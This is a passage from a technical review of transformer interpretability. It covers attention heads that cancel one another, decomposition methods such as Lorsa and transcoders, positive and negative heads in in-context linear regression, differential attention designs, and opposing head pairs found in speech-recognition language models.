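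A gated block would separate the rules of a cancelling pair, but it would also remove the cancellation. Gates let the attention weights sum to less than one, so a gated head can output zero without a source whose value is zero. It can implement [0]…[1] → [4] by opening its gate only for attention from 1 to 0, so it produces no other output that a second head would have to cancel.

The test for single-head rules would also miss a canceller. The team assigned a rule to a single head if the right token kept the highest logit when they zeroed any or all of the other heads. In the worked example, head 0 passes for every rule because it predicts 4 after 1 with or without head 1. The test does not check that the head outputs zero when token 0 is missing. Some of the four rules that seemed to be implemented by single heads in the original model may therefore have depended on a canceller.

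*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to real language models. Its method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), replaces the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 units, and the 32 heads in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B with about 32,000. Each unit reads a single number from each source and writes in a single direction. Groups of units share a QK circuit, and only the 64 or 128 most active units contribute at any position. The units learn to reproduce the original layer's total output.

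The researchers compared Lorsa units with the features of sparse autoencoders, networks that describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features out of many. A language model wrote a description of each unit or feature and then tried to predict its activity from the description. Lorsa did better in 6 of 24 comparisons, worse in 3 and about equally well in 15. Lorsa also recovered known types of head, such as induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before. In one set of runs, Lorsa left about 11% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained.

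He and colleagues also traced the units in Pythia-160M back to the original heads. About half came mainly from one head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more, although they report elsewhere in the paper that only about a quarter were spread over several heads. They interpret this spread as evidence of attention superposition.

Lorsa would probably hide a conditional cancellation, because it learns to reproduce the layer's total output, which is zero on 9 7 8 1. It can also represent a rule without a canceller, because it sets negative activations to zero. For example, a unit could write in the direction of 4 and divide its attention equally between 0 and the current token, with values of 20 for 0, 0 for 1 and −20 for 2. With 0 in the text, its activation is 10 after 1 and 0 after 2. Without 0, it is 0 after 1 and −20 after 2, which becomes 0. The unit is therefore active exactly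 when the rule applies. Tracing it back on the texts where it is active would attribute its activation to head 0 alone, since head 1 contributes almost nothing there.

*Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports several experiments at Anthropic. The researchers first trained a layer of many simple heads to imitate an existing layer. Some of the heads implemented recognisable skip-trigrams, but the results were messy and the researchers could not get the training to work well. They had more success with multi-token transcoders, in which a feature detects something at the source position, moves to the destination through a weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, and writes in one direction there. The weights can be negative.

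Such a feature could represent the cancelling pair. Suppose it detects the token 1, writes in the direction of 4, and uses head 0's pattern minus head 1's. The combined weight on the final 1 is then 0.980 − 0.0067 ≈ 0.973 in 0 7 8 1 and exactly zero in 9 7 8 1. One feature captures the rule, and the opposite signs of its head weights show that the layer computes it by cancellation. But the feature takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why head 1 attends more to 0 than to 1.

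Jermyn and colleagues trained their transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model and compared them with a version that tied each feature to one head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and its features were harder to interpret. The researchers took this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. They did not test the transcoders on a known cancelling pair, but cancellation between heads could contribute to the gap, since a feature tied to one head cannot subtract another head's pattern.

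Another of their experiments shows that a decomposition can introduce cancellations of its own. The researchers tried to express attention scores as sums of contributions from matched pairs of query and key features. About a thousand features, all related to induction, accounted for nearly all of the scores. When they trained on several heads at once and allowed contributions of either sign, the remaining features tended to cancel, with half raising attention scores and half lowering them. The researchers found this puzzling and suspected that the method's restrictions caused it. A cancelling pair in a decomposition is therefore weak evidence of one in the original model.

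Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose a model's weights instead of training a substitute layer. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and look for the few that matter on each input. Removing any combination of the other pieces, wholly or in part, should leave the output almost unchanged. An optimiser searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

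On 9 7 8 1, removing both heads changes nothing, so a method that removes all supposedly unimportant pieces at once could discard the pair. But removing only one of the heads does change the output. By this standard, two pieces that behave this way are both important, and Bushnaq and colleagues name cancellation as one possible cause. Their pieces can span several heads, however, so the method might instead find a single piece that reads the difference between the two heads' results and writes 4. That piece would be active only when 0 is present, and its weights would have opposite signs in the two heads.

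They tried the method on a four-layer language model with six heads per layer. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and an average of 205 of them mattered at any one position. In the second layer, most of the pieces they examined from the query and key matrices had weights in several heads. Removing one query piece there sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly.

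The pieces the method leaves out can matter too. After "The princess lost", the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. With only the 150 pieces selected for that prediction, the probability rose to 1.000, so the discarded pieces had on balance been lowering it. When an optimiser chose which discarded pieces to put back, the probability fell to 0.443. The method also only partly meets the strict standard over the whole model. The output's divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation but more than 25 after 160 steps, so a cancelling pair could still go undetected.

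### Reading heads without replacing them

Other work at Anthropic leaves the heads as they are and tries to explain their behaviour. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features at the destination and features at the source. The tool HeadVis (Luger and colleagues, 2026) lets a researcher apply this analysis to any pair of tokens. It also displays the texts on which a head is most active and plots the head's queries, keys and outputs to show whether they form clusters.

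The head that tracks line width produced separate clusters in the plots for lines, split words and split years, while a head that helps answer multiple-choice questions produced one continuous cloud. The researchers' best guess is that this second head has one general function, which is to find content that earlier layers have marked as relevant and copy it. They remain unsure because they can't describe the function precisely enough to test it on new text. They add that even a head with several unrelated behaviours need not involve superposition. A head's output has many dimensions, so it can write the result of each behaviour in its own direction, and later layers can tell these directions apart.

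HeadVis would display the two heads of a cancelling pair separately, and a researcher who compared texts with and without 0 could see head 1's attention move. Analyzing individual token pairs would not explain the move, because head 1's score from the final 1 to itself is 5 in both texts and only the competition from 0 differs. Luger and colleagues acknowledge that they have examined only one pair of tokens at a time, so they do not know how often heads follow the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise B".

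Luger and colleagues also suspect that real language models spread some behaviours over several heads, but they say they have no confirmed example. This is more cautious than *Progress on Attention*, which reported significant evidence of attention superposition. The claims are compatible because the earlier evidence came from the average performance of transcoders, whereas Luger and colleagues want one behaviour worked out in full. They are looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only when several heads are considered together. The textbook cancelling pair would not qualify, because each of its heads follows a simple rule. The mixed version that training produces comes closer, but so far researchers have found it only in toy models.

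## Positive and negative heads in a model trained on linear regression

In models trained on linear regression, a pair of heads cancels only part of what it writes. The part common to both outputs cancels on every input, and the remainders add up to the answer. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, found that such pairs form in ordinary training from random starting weights, and explained most of why this happens.

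### The task and the trained heads

The model receives $L$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its answer $y_i$, and then a new input $x_q$ whose answer it must predict. Each input is a list of $d$ random numbers, and its answer is a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise, $y_i = \beta \cdot x_i + \epsilon_i$. The weights $\beta$ stay the same within a sequence but change from one sequence to the next, so the model has to infer them from the examples. In the main experiments, $d = 5$, $L = 40$ and the noise had a variance of 0.1. The model was a single layer of softmax attention without an MLP.

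Each source position holds one example, input and answer together, and the destination is the position of $x_q$. After training, two numbers per head were enough to describe what the model computed. The QK circuit multiplies the similarity $s_i = x_i \cdot x_q$ by a number $w$ to get the attention score, and the OV circuit multiplies the answer $y_i$ by a number $\mu$. A head therefore writes

$$\mu \sum_{i=1}^{L} a_i y_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{w s_i}}{\sum_k e^{w s_k}},$$

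and the prediction is the sum over heads.

Within each head, $w$ and $\mu$ had the same sign. A positive head attends most to examples whose inputs resemble $x_q$, and adds their average answer. A negative head attends most to examples whose inputs point away from $x_q$, and subtracts their average answer. Subtracting makes sense because reversing the input of a linear rule reverses the sign of its answer. If an input opposite to $x_q$ has the answer −3, the answer for $x_q$ is probably near 3. A negative head therefore helps move the prediction towards the correct answer, so it is not a suppressing head.

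| Trained model | $w$ | $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.52 | 1.42 |
| Two heads: positive | 0.13 | 3.5 |
| Two heads: negative | −0.13 | −3.5 |
| Four heads: one positive | 0.13 | 3.5 |
| Four heads: two negative | −0.13 each | −3.5 in total |
| Four heads: one dummy | about 0 | about 0 |

In every model with at least two heads, the output weights $\mu$ summed to about zero and the active heads had nearly the same $w$ apart from its sign. The models with two, three and four heads made almost identical predictions. In models with three or four heads, each extra head either acted as another positive or negative head or became what He and colleagues call a dummy head, depending on the random seed. A dummy head spreads its attention evenly over the examples and multiplies the result by almost zero, so it outputs almost nothing on any input, whereas a no-op head in a language model has a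 larger output on some texts.

### Subtracting two softmaxes

When $w$ is small, $e^{w s_i}$ is close to $1 + w s_i$. The denominator of the softmax is then close to $L(1 + w\bar{s})$, where $\bar{s}$ is the mean similarity. Dividing, and dropping terms in $w^2$, gives

$$a_i \approx \frac{1}{L}\bigl(1 + w(s_i - \bar{s})\bigr).$$

The first term gives every example the same weight, $1/L$. It is there because the weights must sum to one. The second term shifts some attention towards examples with above-average similarity. With $-w$ in place of $w$, the first term stays the same and the second changes sign. The two heads' weighted averages are therefore

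$$\bar{y} + \frac{w}{L}\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})\,y_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar{y} - \frac{w}{L}\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})\,y_i,$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the mean answer. The output weights $\mu$ and $-\mu$ subtract the second average from the first, which removes $\bar{y}$ and doubles the rest:

$$\hat{y}_q \approx \frac{2\mu w}{L}\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})\,y_i.$$

To check the approximation with two examples, let the similarities be 1 and −1, the answers 3 and 1, and $w = 0.1$. The positive head's attention weights are 0.5498 and 0.4502, so its average is 2.0997. The negative head has the same weights in reverse order, so its average is 1.9003. The difference is 0.199, and the formula gives $\frac{0.2}{2}(1 \cdot 3 - 1 \cdot 1) = 0.2$. The two values are close because the terms in $w^2$ also cancel in the subtraction, leaving an error of order $w^3$.

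Subtracting one head's attention weights from the other's gives about 0.0997 for the first example and −0.0997 for the second. The pair can therefore give an example a negative weight, and its weights sum to zero instead of one. If all examples were equally similar to $x_q$, the pair would output exactly zero. Either head alone would do so only if the answers averaged to zero. Differential attention, which a later section covers, builds a similar subtraction into the architecture.

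### One step of gradient descent

The pair's formula is also a standard step in fitting a linear rule. Suppose one starts with the guess $\beta = 0$ and wants to reduce the squared error $\frac{1}{2L}\sum_i (\beta \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$. Gradient descent changes $\beta$ in the direction that reduces the error fastest, which at zero is $\frac{1}{L}\sum_i y_i x_i$. After one step of size $\eta$, the prediction for $x_q$ is

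$$\frac{\eta}{L}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q) = \frac{\eta}{L}\sum_i s_i y_i.$$

Subtracting the mean input from every $x_i$ beforehand replaces $s_i$ with $s_i - \bar{s}$, and the result is the pair's output with $\eta = 2\mu w$. He and colleagues call this debiased gradient descent. The step describes what one pass through the layer computes; the model's weights do not change while it processes the examples.

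The trained pair had $w = 0.1267$ and $\mu = 3.5006$, which gives a step size of 0.887, close to the theoretical best value of 0.879 for this $d$, $L$ and noise. Its prediction error also closely followed that of gradient descent at other sequence lengths. The evidence that the model removes the mean comes from the form of its weights. The error curves alone could not show this, because the ordinary and debiased steps had practically the same error when the inputs were centred on zero.

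Two comparisons suggest that the model learns both a positive and a negative head because attention weights must sum to one, not because softmax uses an exponential. Linear attention omits the softmax, so its weights need not sum to one, and a single head can learn the gradient step. But when He and colleagues kept the division by the sum and replaced the exponential with $1 + Cx$, $(1 + Cx)^2$ or $1 + \tanh x$, positive and negative heads formed again, with step sizes between 0.88 and 1.01.

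The normalisation also helps when there are more examples than in training, because it turns a sum over examples into an average. The softmax models trained on 40 examples kept improving when given up to 100. Linear attention has the factor $1/40$ fixed in its weights, and its error began to rise beyond 40 examples.

### What a single head does instead

A single head cannot remove the mean answer. To match the pair's step size with $w = 0.127$, it would need an output weight of about 7, which would add seven times the mean answer to its prediction. Over 40 examples, the mean answer has a variance of $1.1/40 = 0.0275$. Multiplying the mean by 7 multiplies this variance by 49, to about 1.35, which is more than the correct prediction's variance of 1.

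The trained single head avoided this with sharper attention and a smaller output weight. The head estimates the answer from the answers of similar examples, a method statisticians call kernel regression. This method also works for curved relationships, but it makes less use of the fact that the rule is linear. An approximate formula derived by He and colleagues gives an error of about 0.27 for the best single head and 0.12 for the pair, excluding the noise in the new answer, which no method can predict.

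The same formula predicts that removing either head of the trained pair would raise the error from 0.12 to about 0.67, because the remaining head supplies only half of the gradient step and nothing cancels its share of the mean answer. A researcher could conclude from this that each head is responsible for most of the model's performance. Mean ablation would give the same result, because each head's output averages to zero over many sequences.

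### How training produces the pair

The approximate error formula also explains why the heads take these values. Let $M_k = \sum_h \mu_h w_h^k$, summed over the heads, so that $M_0$ is the sum of the output weights and $M_1$ is the size of the gradient step. With noise variance $\sigma^2$, the error is roughly

$$\sigma^2 + (1 - M_1)^2 + \frac{1+\sigma^2}{L}\left(M_0^2 + d\,M_1^2 + \frac{d^2}{2}M_2^2 + \frac{d^3}{6}M_3^2 + \dots\right).$$

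The model predicts well only when $M_1$ is near 1, and every other $M_k$ adds error. $M_0$ is zero when the output weights sum to zero. If the heads also have the same $|w|$, then $M_2$ and all later even terms are zero too. The odd terms after $M_1$ can't be zero, because $w$ and $\mu$ have the same sign in each head, but for a fixed $M_1$ they shrink as $w$ shrinks. The ideal is therefore a limit that no finite weights reach, in which $w$ approaches zero and $\mu$ grows without bound. At $w = 0.127$, however, the formula is already within about 0.0001 of its limiting value. Because so little improvement remains, where training stops depends on details such as the learning rate and the number of steps.

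Early in training, when all weights are small, the gradient moves each head's $w$ in the direction of its $\mu$ and vice versa, so their signs come to agree. At the same time, the $M_0$ term pushes all output weights by the same amount until they sum to zero. The higher terms produce the equal strengths later.

In the experiments, the size of $w$ first rose and then fell, while the total output weight on each side kept growing. He and colleagues reproduced this by following the gradient of the approximate formula for two heads that start at 0.001 and −0.001. Both $w$ and $\mu$ grew exponentially at first. Then $w$ peaked at about 0.57 and declined, while $\mu$ kept rising and their product levelled off. $w$ peaks because a larger $w$ at first helps build up the gradient step, but once the step is nearly the right size, the model can reduce the remaining error by lowering $w$ and raising $\mu$.

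### What is proved and what is observed

The proofs assume that two numbers can describe each head. He and colleagues observed this form consistently in trained heads across head counts and training settings, but did not prove that training produces it. They prove that the approximate formula is close to the true error when there are many examples and the weights are not too large. They also prove that a balanced pair approaches the gradient step as $w$ shrinks, and that among models whose active heads have equal strength, the approximate error is lowest in that limit. They acknowledge that they have no such guarantee for the true error. Their account of the training process also assumes the two-number form, and they call the part covering the last phase heuristic.

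A further theorem compares the gradient step with the best possible predictor for this task, ridge regression. The paper describes the trained model as nearly optimal "up to a proportional factor", but that factor matters. For the experiment's noise level and ratio of $d$ to $L$, the paper's limiting formulas give a total error of about 0.22 for the gradient step and 0.11 for ridge regression. Noise accounts for 0.10 of each, leaving about 0.12 for the gradient step and 0.014 for ridge regression. The pair of heads does much better than a single head, but ridge regression would remove most of the pair's remaining error above the noise.

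### Earlier work on two heads

Cui, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Superiority of Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Linear Regression*, had already argued that a second head helps because it allows negative weights. Their proof compares errors and assumes the opposite signs instead of deriving them from training. In their worked case, the output weights are in the ratio 2 to −1, so they do not sum to zero. One setting of a parameter $c$ gives both heads the same attention pattern, which makes the pair equivalent to a single head. They showed that another setting is better, so two heads can do better than one.

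They also found that the error falls in proportion to $1/L$ with one head or two, and that the second head only lowers the constant. The formula from He and colleagues is consistent with this, since with many examples it puts the best single head's avoidable error at about $e \approx 2.7$ times the pair's. The gap is thus a fixed factor, although the later paper describes it as an improvement in the statistical rate.

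Cui and colleagues found that error kept falling with more than two heads, whereas He and colleagues later saw no gain beyond two. In Cui and colleagues' models with an embedding size of 128, the error fell from 0.166 with one head to 0.0058 with eight and 0.0024 with sixteen, then rose again when each head had fewer dimensions than the inputs. Their set-up differed in using answers without noise and a trained layer that first mapped the examples into a larger space. Extra heads may be useful in that set-up in a way that the two-number description does not capture.

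### Several tasks at once

Training can also find solutions without opposite heads. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, analysed models that solve several regression tasks at once, with as many heads as tasks. When training began from a specially chosen starting point, each task ended up with one head, which worked like the best single head for that task, without a second head to cancel the mean.

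He and colleagues trained models from random starting points on two tasks that shared some of their inputs. A model with two heads formed one opposite pair that served both tasks, and a model with four heads formed a separate pair for each. A model with three heads had too few for separate pairs, so one head was positive for both tasks, one was negative for both, and the third was negative for the first task and positive for the second. The output weights still summed to zero for each task, and the three heads together approximated two separate gradient steps. In such a model, a head can be called positive or negative only for a particular task. The researchers describe this as superposition, but the pattern varied between runs and they studied only this small case.

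### What the task leaves out

The regression models have no vocabulary and no logits, so no head can lower the score of a particular word. They have only one layer, so no later head can read and erase an earlier head's output. Each example's input and answer share a position, whereas in text a question and its answer usually occupy different tokens, so an earlier layer would have to bring them together. The models have no positional information because the order of the examples is irrelevant.

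The data also favour a pair of opposite heads. Inputs are symmetric around zero and every relationship is linear, so an example that points away from $x_q$ is as informative as one that resembles it. Words generally have no such opposites. When the input numbers were correlated, the two heads stayed opposite and their QK circuits adapted to the correlations. But Chen and colleagues found that their solution for linear tasks transfers poorly to nonlinear ones, and He and colleagues leave nonlinear data and deeper models to future work.

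## Head pairs that cancel attention noise in pretrained models

The heads trained on linear regression learned to subtract one softmax average from another. Engineers have also built this subtraction into language models, as differential attention. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (Fedorchenko and Alumäe, 2026) reports that each of three language models without differential attention has a pair of heads that together behave roughly like one differential head.

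### Differential attention

*Differential Transformer* (2024) introduced the design to reduce attention noise, the attention a head gives to irrelevant positions. These weights may be tiny individually, but they add up in a long text. In one test, a model had to retrieve a fact from the end of a long context. An ordinary transformer gave the answer an attention score of 0.09 and the irrelevant text 0.49, while a differential transformer gave the answer 0.40 and the irrelevant text 0.01.

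A differential head has two sets of queries and keys but only one set of values. It computes two softmax maps, multiplies the second by a learned number $\lambda$, and subtracts it from the first:

$$o_t = W_O \sum_{j \le t} \bigl(a^{(1)}_{tj} - \lambda\, a^{(2)}_{tj}\bigr)\, v_j.$$

Suppose there are three positions and only the first is relevant. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the maps might combine as

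$$(0.6,\ 0.2,\ 0.2) - 0.5 \times (0.2,\ 0.4,\ 0.4) = (0.5,\ 0,\ 0).$$

Both maps give every position a positive weight, yet the head reads only the first position. Noise-cancelling headphones similarly subtract what two signals have in common. With $\lambda = 0.75$, the weights would be (0.45, −0.1, −0.1), so the head would subtract a tenth of the value at each of the other two positions. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues, 2026) works out which weights are possible when $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The weights must sum to $1 - \lambda$, and the negative ones can add up to at most $\lambda$ in size. A head can get arbitrarily close to any set of weights that meets both conditions.

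In the original experiments, differential transformers needed about 65% as many parameters or training tokens as ordinary transformers to reach the same loss. They also recalled two of six facts in a text of about 4,000 tokens with 85% accuracy, compared with 55% for the ordinary transformer.

In *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025) attribute the gains of differential transformers partly to negative attention weights, which let a head count a position against something instead of ignoring it. They trained a differential transformer and compared its two attention maps. The maps were most alike on positions that received little attention, as noise cancellation would require. But a substantial fraction of the final weights were negative, and outside the lowest layers fewer were close to zero than in an ordinary transformer,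 so the benefit may not come from silencing irrelevant positions. The paper also reports less redundancy between heads and smoother training, and the smoother training depended largely on $\lambda$ being learnable.

### Later versions and Cog Attention

In *Differential Transformer V2*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) let $\lambda$ vary by token and head but keep it between 0 and 1. They also drop a step that rescaled each head's output to a standard size. For a head that spreads its attention evenly over 8,192 tokens, that step could magnify the output about 90 times, which made large training runs unstable. After a trillion training tokens, the new version's loss was 0.02 to 0.03 lower than an ordinary transformer's, though the experiments were still running at publication.

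In *Grouped Differential Attention* (2025), Motif Technologies made several "signal" heads share one "noise" head, whose output the model subtracts from each of theirs. Among models with about 0.9 billion parameters, three signal heads per noise head gave an average benchmark gain of 0.88% over equal numbers of each, while eleven gave a loss of 2.01%. Ratios of two and five scored slightly below equal numbers, so the advantage of three may be partly chance. The company's *Motif 3* (2026), a language model with 314 billion parameters, uses 64 signal heads and 16 noise heads per layer. Among smaller models of about 10 billion parameters, its attention design reached a given loss with 9.2% fewer training tokens than the same kind of compressed attention without the subtraction.

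*Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) combines subtraction with a threshold that changes with the length of the text. Only scores above the threshold count, and more than 99% of the resulting weights are exactly zero.

Cog Attention, introduced in 2024, produces negative weights with a single attention map. As Skianis and colleagues describe it, the head applies the softmax to the absolute values of the scores and then restores their signs. Scores of 2, 1 and −1 have absolute values of 2, 1 and 1, which give weights of 0.576, 0.212 and −0.212. A source with a score of −10 would normally get almost no weight, but in Cog Attention it gets a large negative weight. Because the absolute values of the weights sum to one, a Cog head still needs small value vectors or contributions that cancel to output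 almost nothing.

Skianis and colleagues compared several of these rules in Backpack models. A Backpack assigns each word a fixed set of vectors, roughly one per sense, and predicts the next token from a weighted sum of them. Differential weights lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 24.60 with softmax to 23.52. Cog Attention was slightly worse than softmax, at 24.72, so negative weights alone do not explain the improvement. In ordinary transformers of the same size, about 70 million parameters, differential attention hardly helped, lowering perplexity only from 21.09 to 21.00. However, each small model was trained only once, and the larger experiments described above showed gains.

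### How ordinary heads can subtract

Skianis and colleagues attribute the difference to what happens after the softmax. A Backpack combines fixed vectors and has no later matrix that could reverse their sign. An ordinary head has $W_V$ and $W_O$, whose entries can be negative, so two heads whose output matrices have opposite signs can subtract one attention map from the other.

*Patch Attention Wisely* (2026), a paper on forecasting, proves that such pairs can produce any fixed set of positive and negative weights over positions. To get (0.5, 0, −0.2), for example, split it into a positive part, (0.5, 0, 0), and a negative part, (0, 0, 0.2). Then add a small number such as 0.1 to every entry, because softmax weights cannot be zero. This gives (0.6, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.3), with sums of 0.8 and 0.5. Dividing each by its sum gives two valid attention maps:

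$$0.8 \times (0.75,\ 0.125,\ 0.125) - 0.5 \times (0.2,\ 0.2,\ 0.6) = (0.5,\ 0,\ -0.2).$$

The factors 0.8 and −0.5 go into the output matrices, and the added 0.1 cancels at every position. This works only if the two heads have the same values.

Ye and colleagues note that an ordinary transformer could learn differential attention by making one head's output matrix the negative of another's. They assume this is hard in practice because two separately trained matrices would have to converge to exact opposites. But Fedorchenko and Alumäe found matrices that are approximate opposites, which is enough for partial cancellation.

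### Finding the pairs

Fedorchenko and Alumäe were studying speech recognition with SLAM-ASR, a design that connects a speech encoder to a language model. A small network, the projector, turns the encoder's output into vectors that the language model reads in place of token embeddings. Training updates only the projector, so any mechanism in the language model's weights was there before it processed speech.

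The language models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2-3B, Gemma 2-2B and Ministral 3-3B. Each received the speech vectors with the prompt "Transcribe the speech:" and generated the transcript one token at a time. One speech vector covers a tenth of a second, so a word usually spans several. A head that locates a word in the speech therefore has more positions to search than in written text, and its attention can leak to more of them.

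To find a pair, the researchers first *blocked* each head by setting its attention scores for all speech positions to minus infinity, and measured how much the loss rose. The head whose blocking raised the loss most became head 1. Head 2 was the head in the same layer whose output pointed most nearly in the opposite direction to head 1's. A pair counted only if both heads gave the speech at least half of their attention on average, and if head 2 opposed head 1 far more than any other head in the layer did.

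All three models contained a pair that met these conditions. The search started from one head per model, so it could find at most one pair in each and gives no estimate of how common such pairs are. The researchers trained the projector three times for each model and got the same pair every time, so the result does not depend on a particular projector. The language model's weights were identical in all three runs, so the runs did not test whether a newly trained language model would develop a pair.

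### The effective attention of a pair

The models use grouped-query attention, a memory-saving design in which several heads share their keys and values. The search did not require the two heads to belong to the same group, but in all three pairs they did. At each speech position $j$, both heads therefore read the same value vector $v_j$. Writing $S$ for the speech positions up to the destination and leaving out the index of the destination, the pair's combined output from the speech is

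$$\sum_{j \in S} \bigl(a^{(1)}_j W_O^{(1)} v_j + a^{(2)}_j W_O^{(2)} v_j\bigr).$$

Now suppose that head 2 writes each value in the direction opposite to head 1, scaled by a number $\lambda$:

$$W_O^{(2)} v_j \approx -\lambda\, W_O^{(1)} v_j.$$

Substituting this into the second term gives

$$W_O^{(1)} \sum_{j \in S} \bigl(a^{(1)}_j - \lambda\, a^{(2)}_j\bigr)\, v_j.$$

This is the output of a single head with the *effective attention* $a^{(1)} - \lambda a^{(2)}$, the same form as in differential attention. Fedorchenko and Alumäe estimated $\lambda$, which is not a separate parameter here, as the value that makes the approximation fit best over all speech positions in their test recordings.

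Sharing values makes the subtraction easier because only the output matrices need to have opposite effects, and only on the value vectors that occur in practice. Otherwise, the product $W_O W_V$ of one head would have to be roughly the negative of the other's. With shared keys, both heads compare their queries with the same vector at each position, so any difference between their attention maps comes from the queries. When Ye and colleagues subtracted heads with different keys and values in their own design, training became unstable and the loss was higher.

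The researchers measured sharpness as the share of attention to speech that fell on the part of the recording containing the word the model had just written. They computed this share for head 1 alone and then for the pair's effective attention. In the earlier example with $\lambda = 0.5$, the share would rise from 60% to 100%. The measure counts only positive weights, so it doesn't reflect how much a pair subtracts at the wrong positions.

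| | Llama 3.2-3B | Gemma 2-2B | Ministral 3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer, head 1 and head 2 | 8: H8 and H6 | 8: H1 and H0 | 14: H0 and H2 |
| Median cosine between the two heads' vectors | −0.72 to −0.74 | −0.66 to −0.67 | −0.78 to −0.79 |
| $\lambda$ | 0.78–0.82 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Share on the word just written, head 1 | 0.52–0.57 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.78–0.80 |
| Share on the word just written, pair | 0.64–0.67 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.80–0.81 |

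The ranges cover the three projectors. The pair's attention is clearly sharper than head 1's in Llama, somewhat sharper in Gemma and hardly sharper in Ministral. Ministral's pair has the most nearly opposite outputs but the smallest gain, so opposition alone does not make attention sharper. Head 2 must also attend to the positions that head 1 should have ignored. If head 2's attention map were the same as head 1's, subtracting it would weaken the output and leave the proportions unchanged.

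The vectors in each pair are also far from exactly opposite, which would give a cosine of −1. At −0.73, only about 53% of the squared length of head 2's vector lies along the line of head 1's. For Gemma's pair, the figure is about 44%. The effective attention therefore describes only part of what the two heads write, and the rest could carry other information.

### Blocking one head or both

The main causal test was to block the heads and let the models transcribe 300 recordings. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% when a model adds many words.

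| Word error rate (%) | Llama 3.2-3B | Gemma 2-2B | Ministral 3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heads blocked | 3.3–3.6 | 3.8–4.0 | 3.0–3.4 |
| Head 1 blocked | 45–56 | 58–149 | 5.1–13.8 |
| Both heads blocked | 3.8–7.2 | 15–39 | 3.3–4.2 |

In Llama, blocking head 1 adds more than 40 percentage points to the error rate. Blocking head 2 as well reduces that increase to less than 4 points. This makes sense if head 2 mainly offsets head 1, because head 2's output does harm when there is nothing for it to offset. If each head made a separate useful contribution, blocking both should do at least as much harm as blocking one.

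Silencing one head at a time can therefore greatly overstate a head's importance. Suppose head 1 adds 6 to the logit of the correct word and head 2 subtracts 5, so together they add 1. Silencing head 1 lowers the logit by 6, and a researcher might conclude that the model depends heavily on this head. Silencing both heads lowers it by only 1. Silencing head 2 alone raises the logit by 5 and makes head 2 look harmful.

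Fedorchenko and Alumäe mainly studied induction heads, which here help the model find the next word in the speech. Blocking the ten strongest induction heads in Llama raised the error rate to between 7.1% and 8.3%, far less than blocking head 1 alone did. Ranking heads by the effect of blocking each one individually would put head 1 at the top. In all three models, the top head in that ranking turned out to have a canceller, so studies that select important heads one at a time could be misled.

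A blocked head still produces output, because its attention moves from the speech to the prompt and the words already written, and it passes on information from those instead. This shift generally does little harm, since blocking ten random heads from the same layers as the induction heads left Llama's and Ministral's error rates almost unchanged and raised Gemma's by about 0.2 points. It could still do more harm in a head as influential as head 1. Fedorchenko and Alumäe did not report the effect of blocking head 1 together with an unrelated head, which would show more directly that the recovery depends on head 2.

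Blocking only head 2 has a smaller effect. It left the error rate unchanged in Gemma and Ministral, even though it also leaves one head without its partner. The three-position example suggests why. Without the second map, the weights are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which are less precise but still largest at the right position. Without the first map, they are (−0.1, −0.2, −0.2), which reverses the sign of the output.

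But if Gemma and Ministral transcribe as well without head 2 as with it, the extra sharpness does not measurably improve their transcripts. Fedorchenko and Alumäe likewise say that the sharper attention describes how the pair attends to speech, not how much recognition depends on it. There is thus stronger evidence that the heads cancel noise than that cancelling it helps the model.

Unlike the other two models, Gemma also makes many more errors when both heads are blocked. Its error rate is then 15% to 39%, which is well below the 58% to 149% for blocking head 1 alone but at least several times the normal rate, so Gemma depends on some information that the pair extracts from the speech. Gemma has only about 200 heads, compared with roughly 670 in Llama and 830 in Ministral, so it may have fewer others that can do the same job.

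### Where the pairs come from

The language models were frozen, so the pairs must have formed during pretraining, but Fedorchenko and Alumäe do not know how. The regression models developed opposite heads because a single head could not remove the average answer, but nobody has shown that language models develop them for a similar reason. The pairs also differ from copy suppression, which a later section covers. A copy suppression head lowers the logits of tokens it attends to, whereas in these pairs one head's attention offsets the other's.

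Fedorchenko and Alumäe contrast their finding with the work of Kong and colleagues, whose method, DEX, adds a differential mechanism to pretrained models. DEX transforms a head's output with a learned matrix and subtracts a multiple of the result from that output. Each head still has a single softmax map, so DEX does not subtract one attention map from another as the pairs do. After brief further training with DEX, the average score of Llama 3.2-3B on eleven language tasks rose by 4.0 points, about twice the gain from the best ordinary fine-tuning method in the comparison. But two tasks account for about nine-tenths of that rise, so it is weak evidence that pretrained models generally lack a useful form of subtraction.

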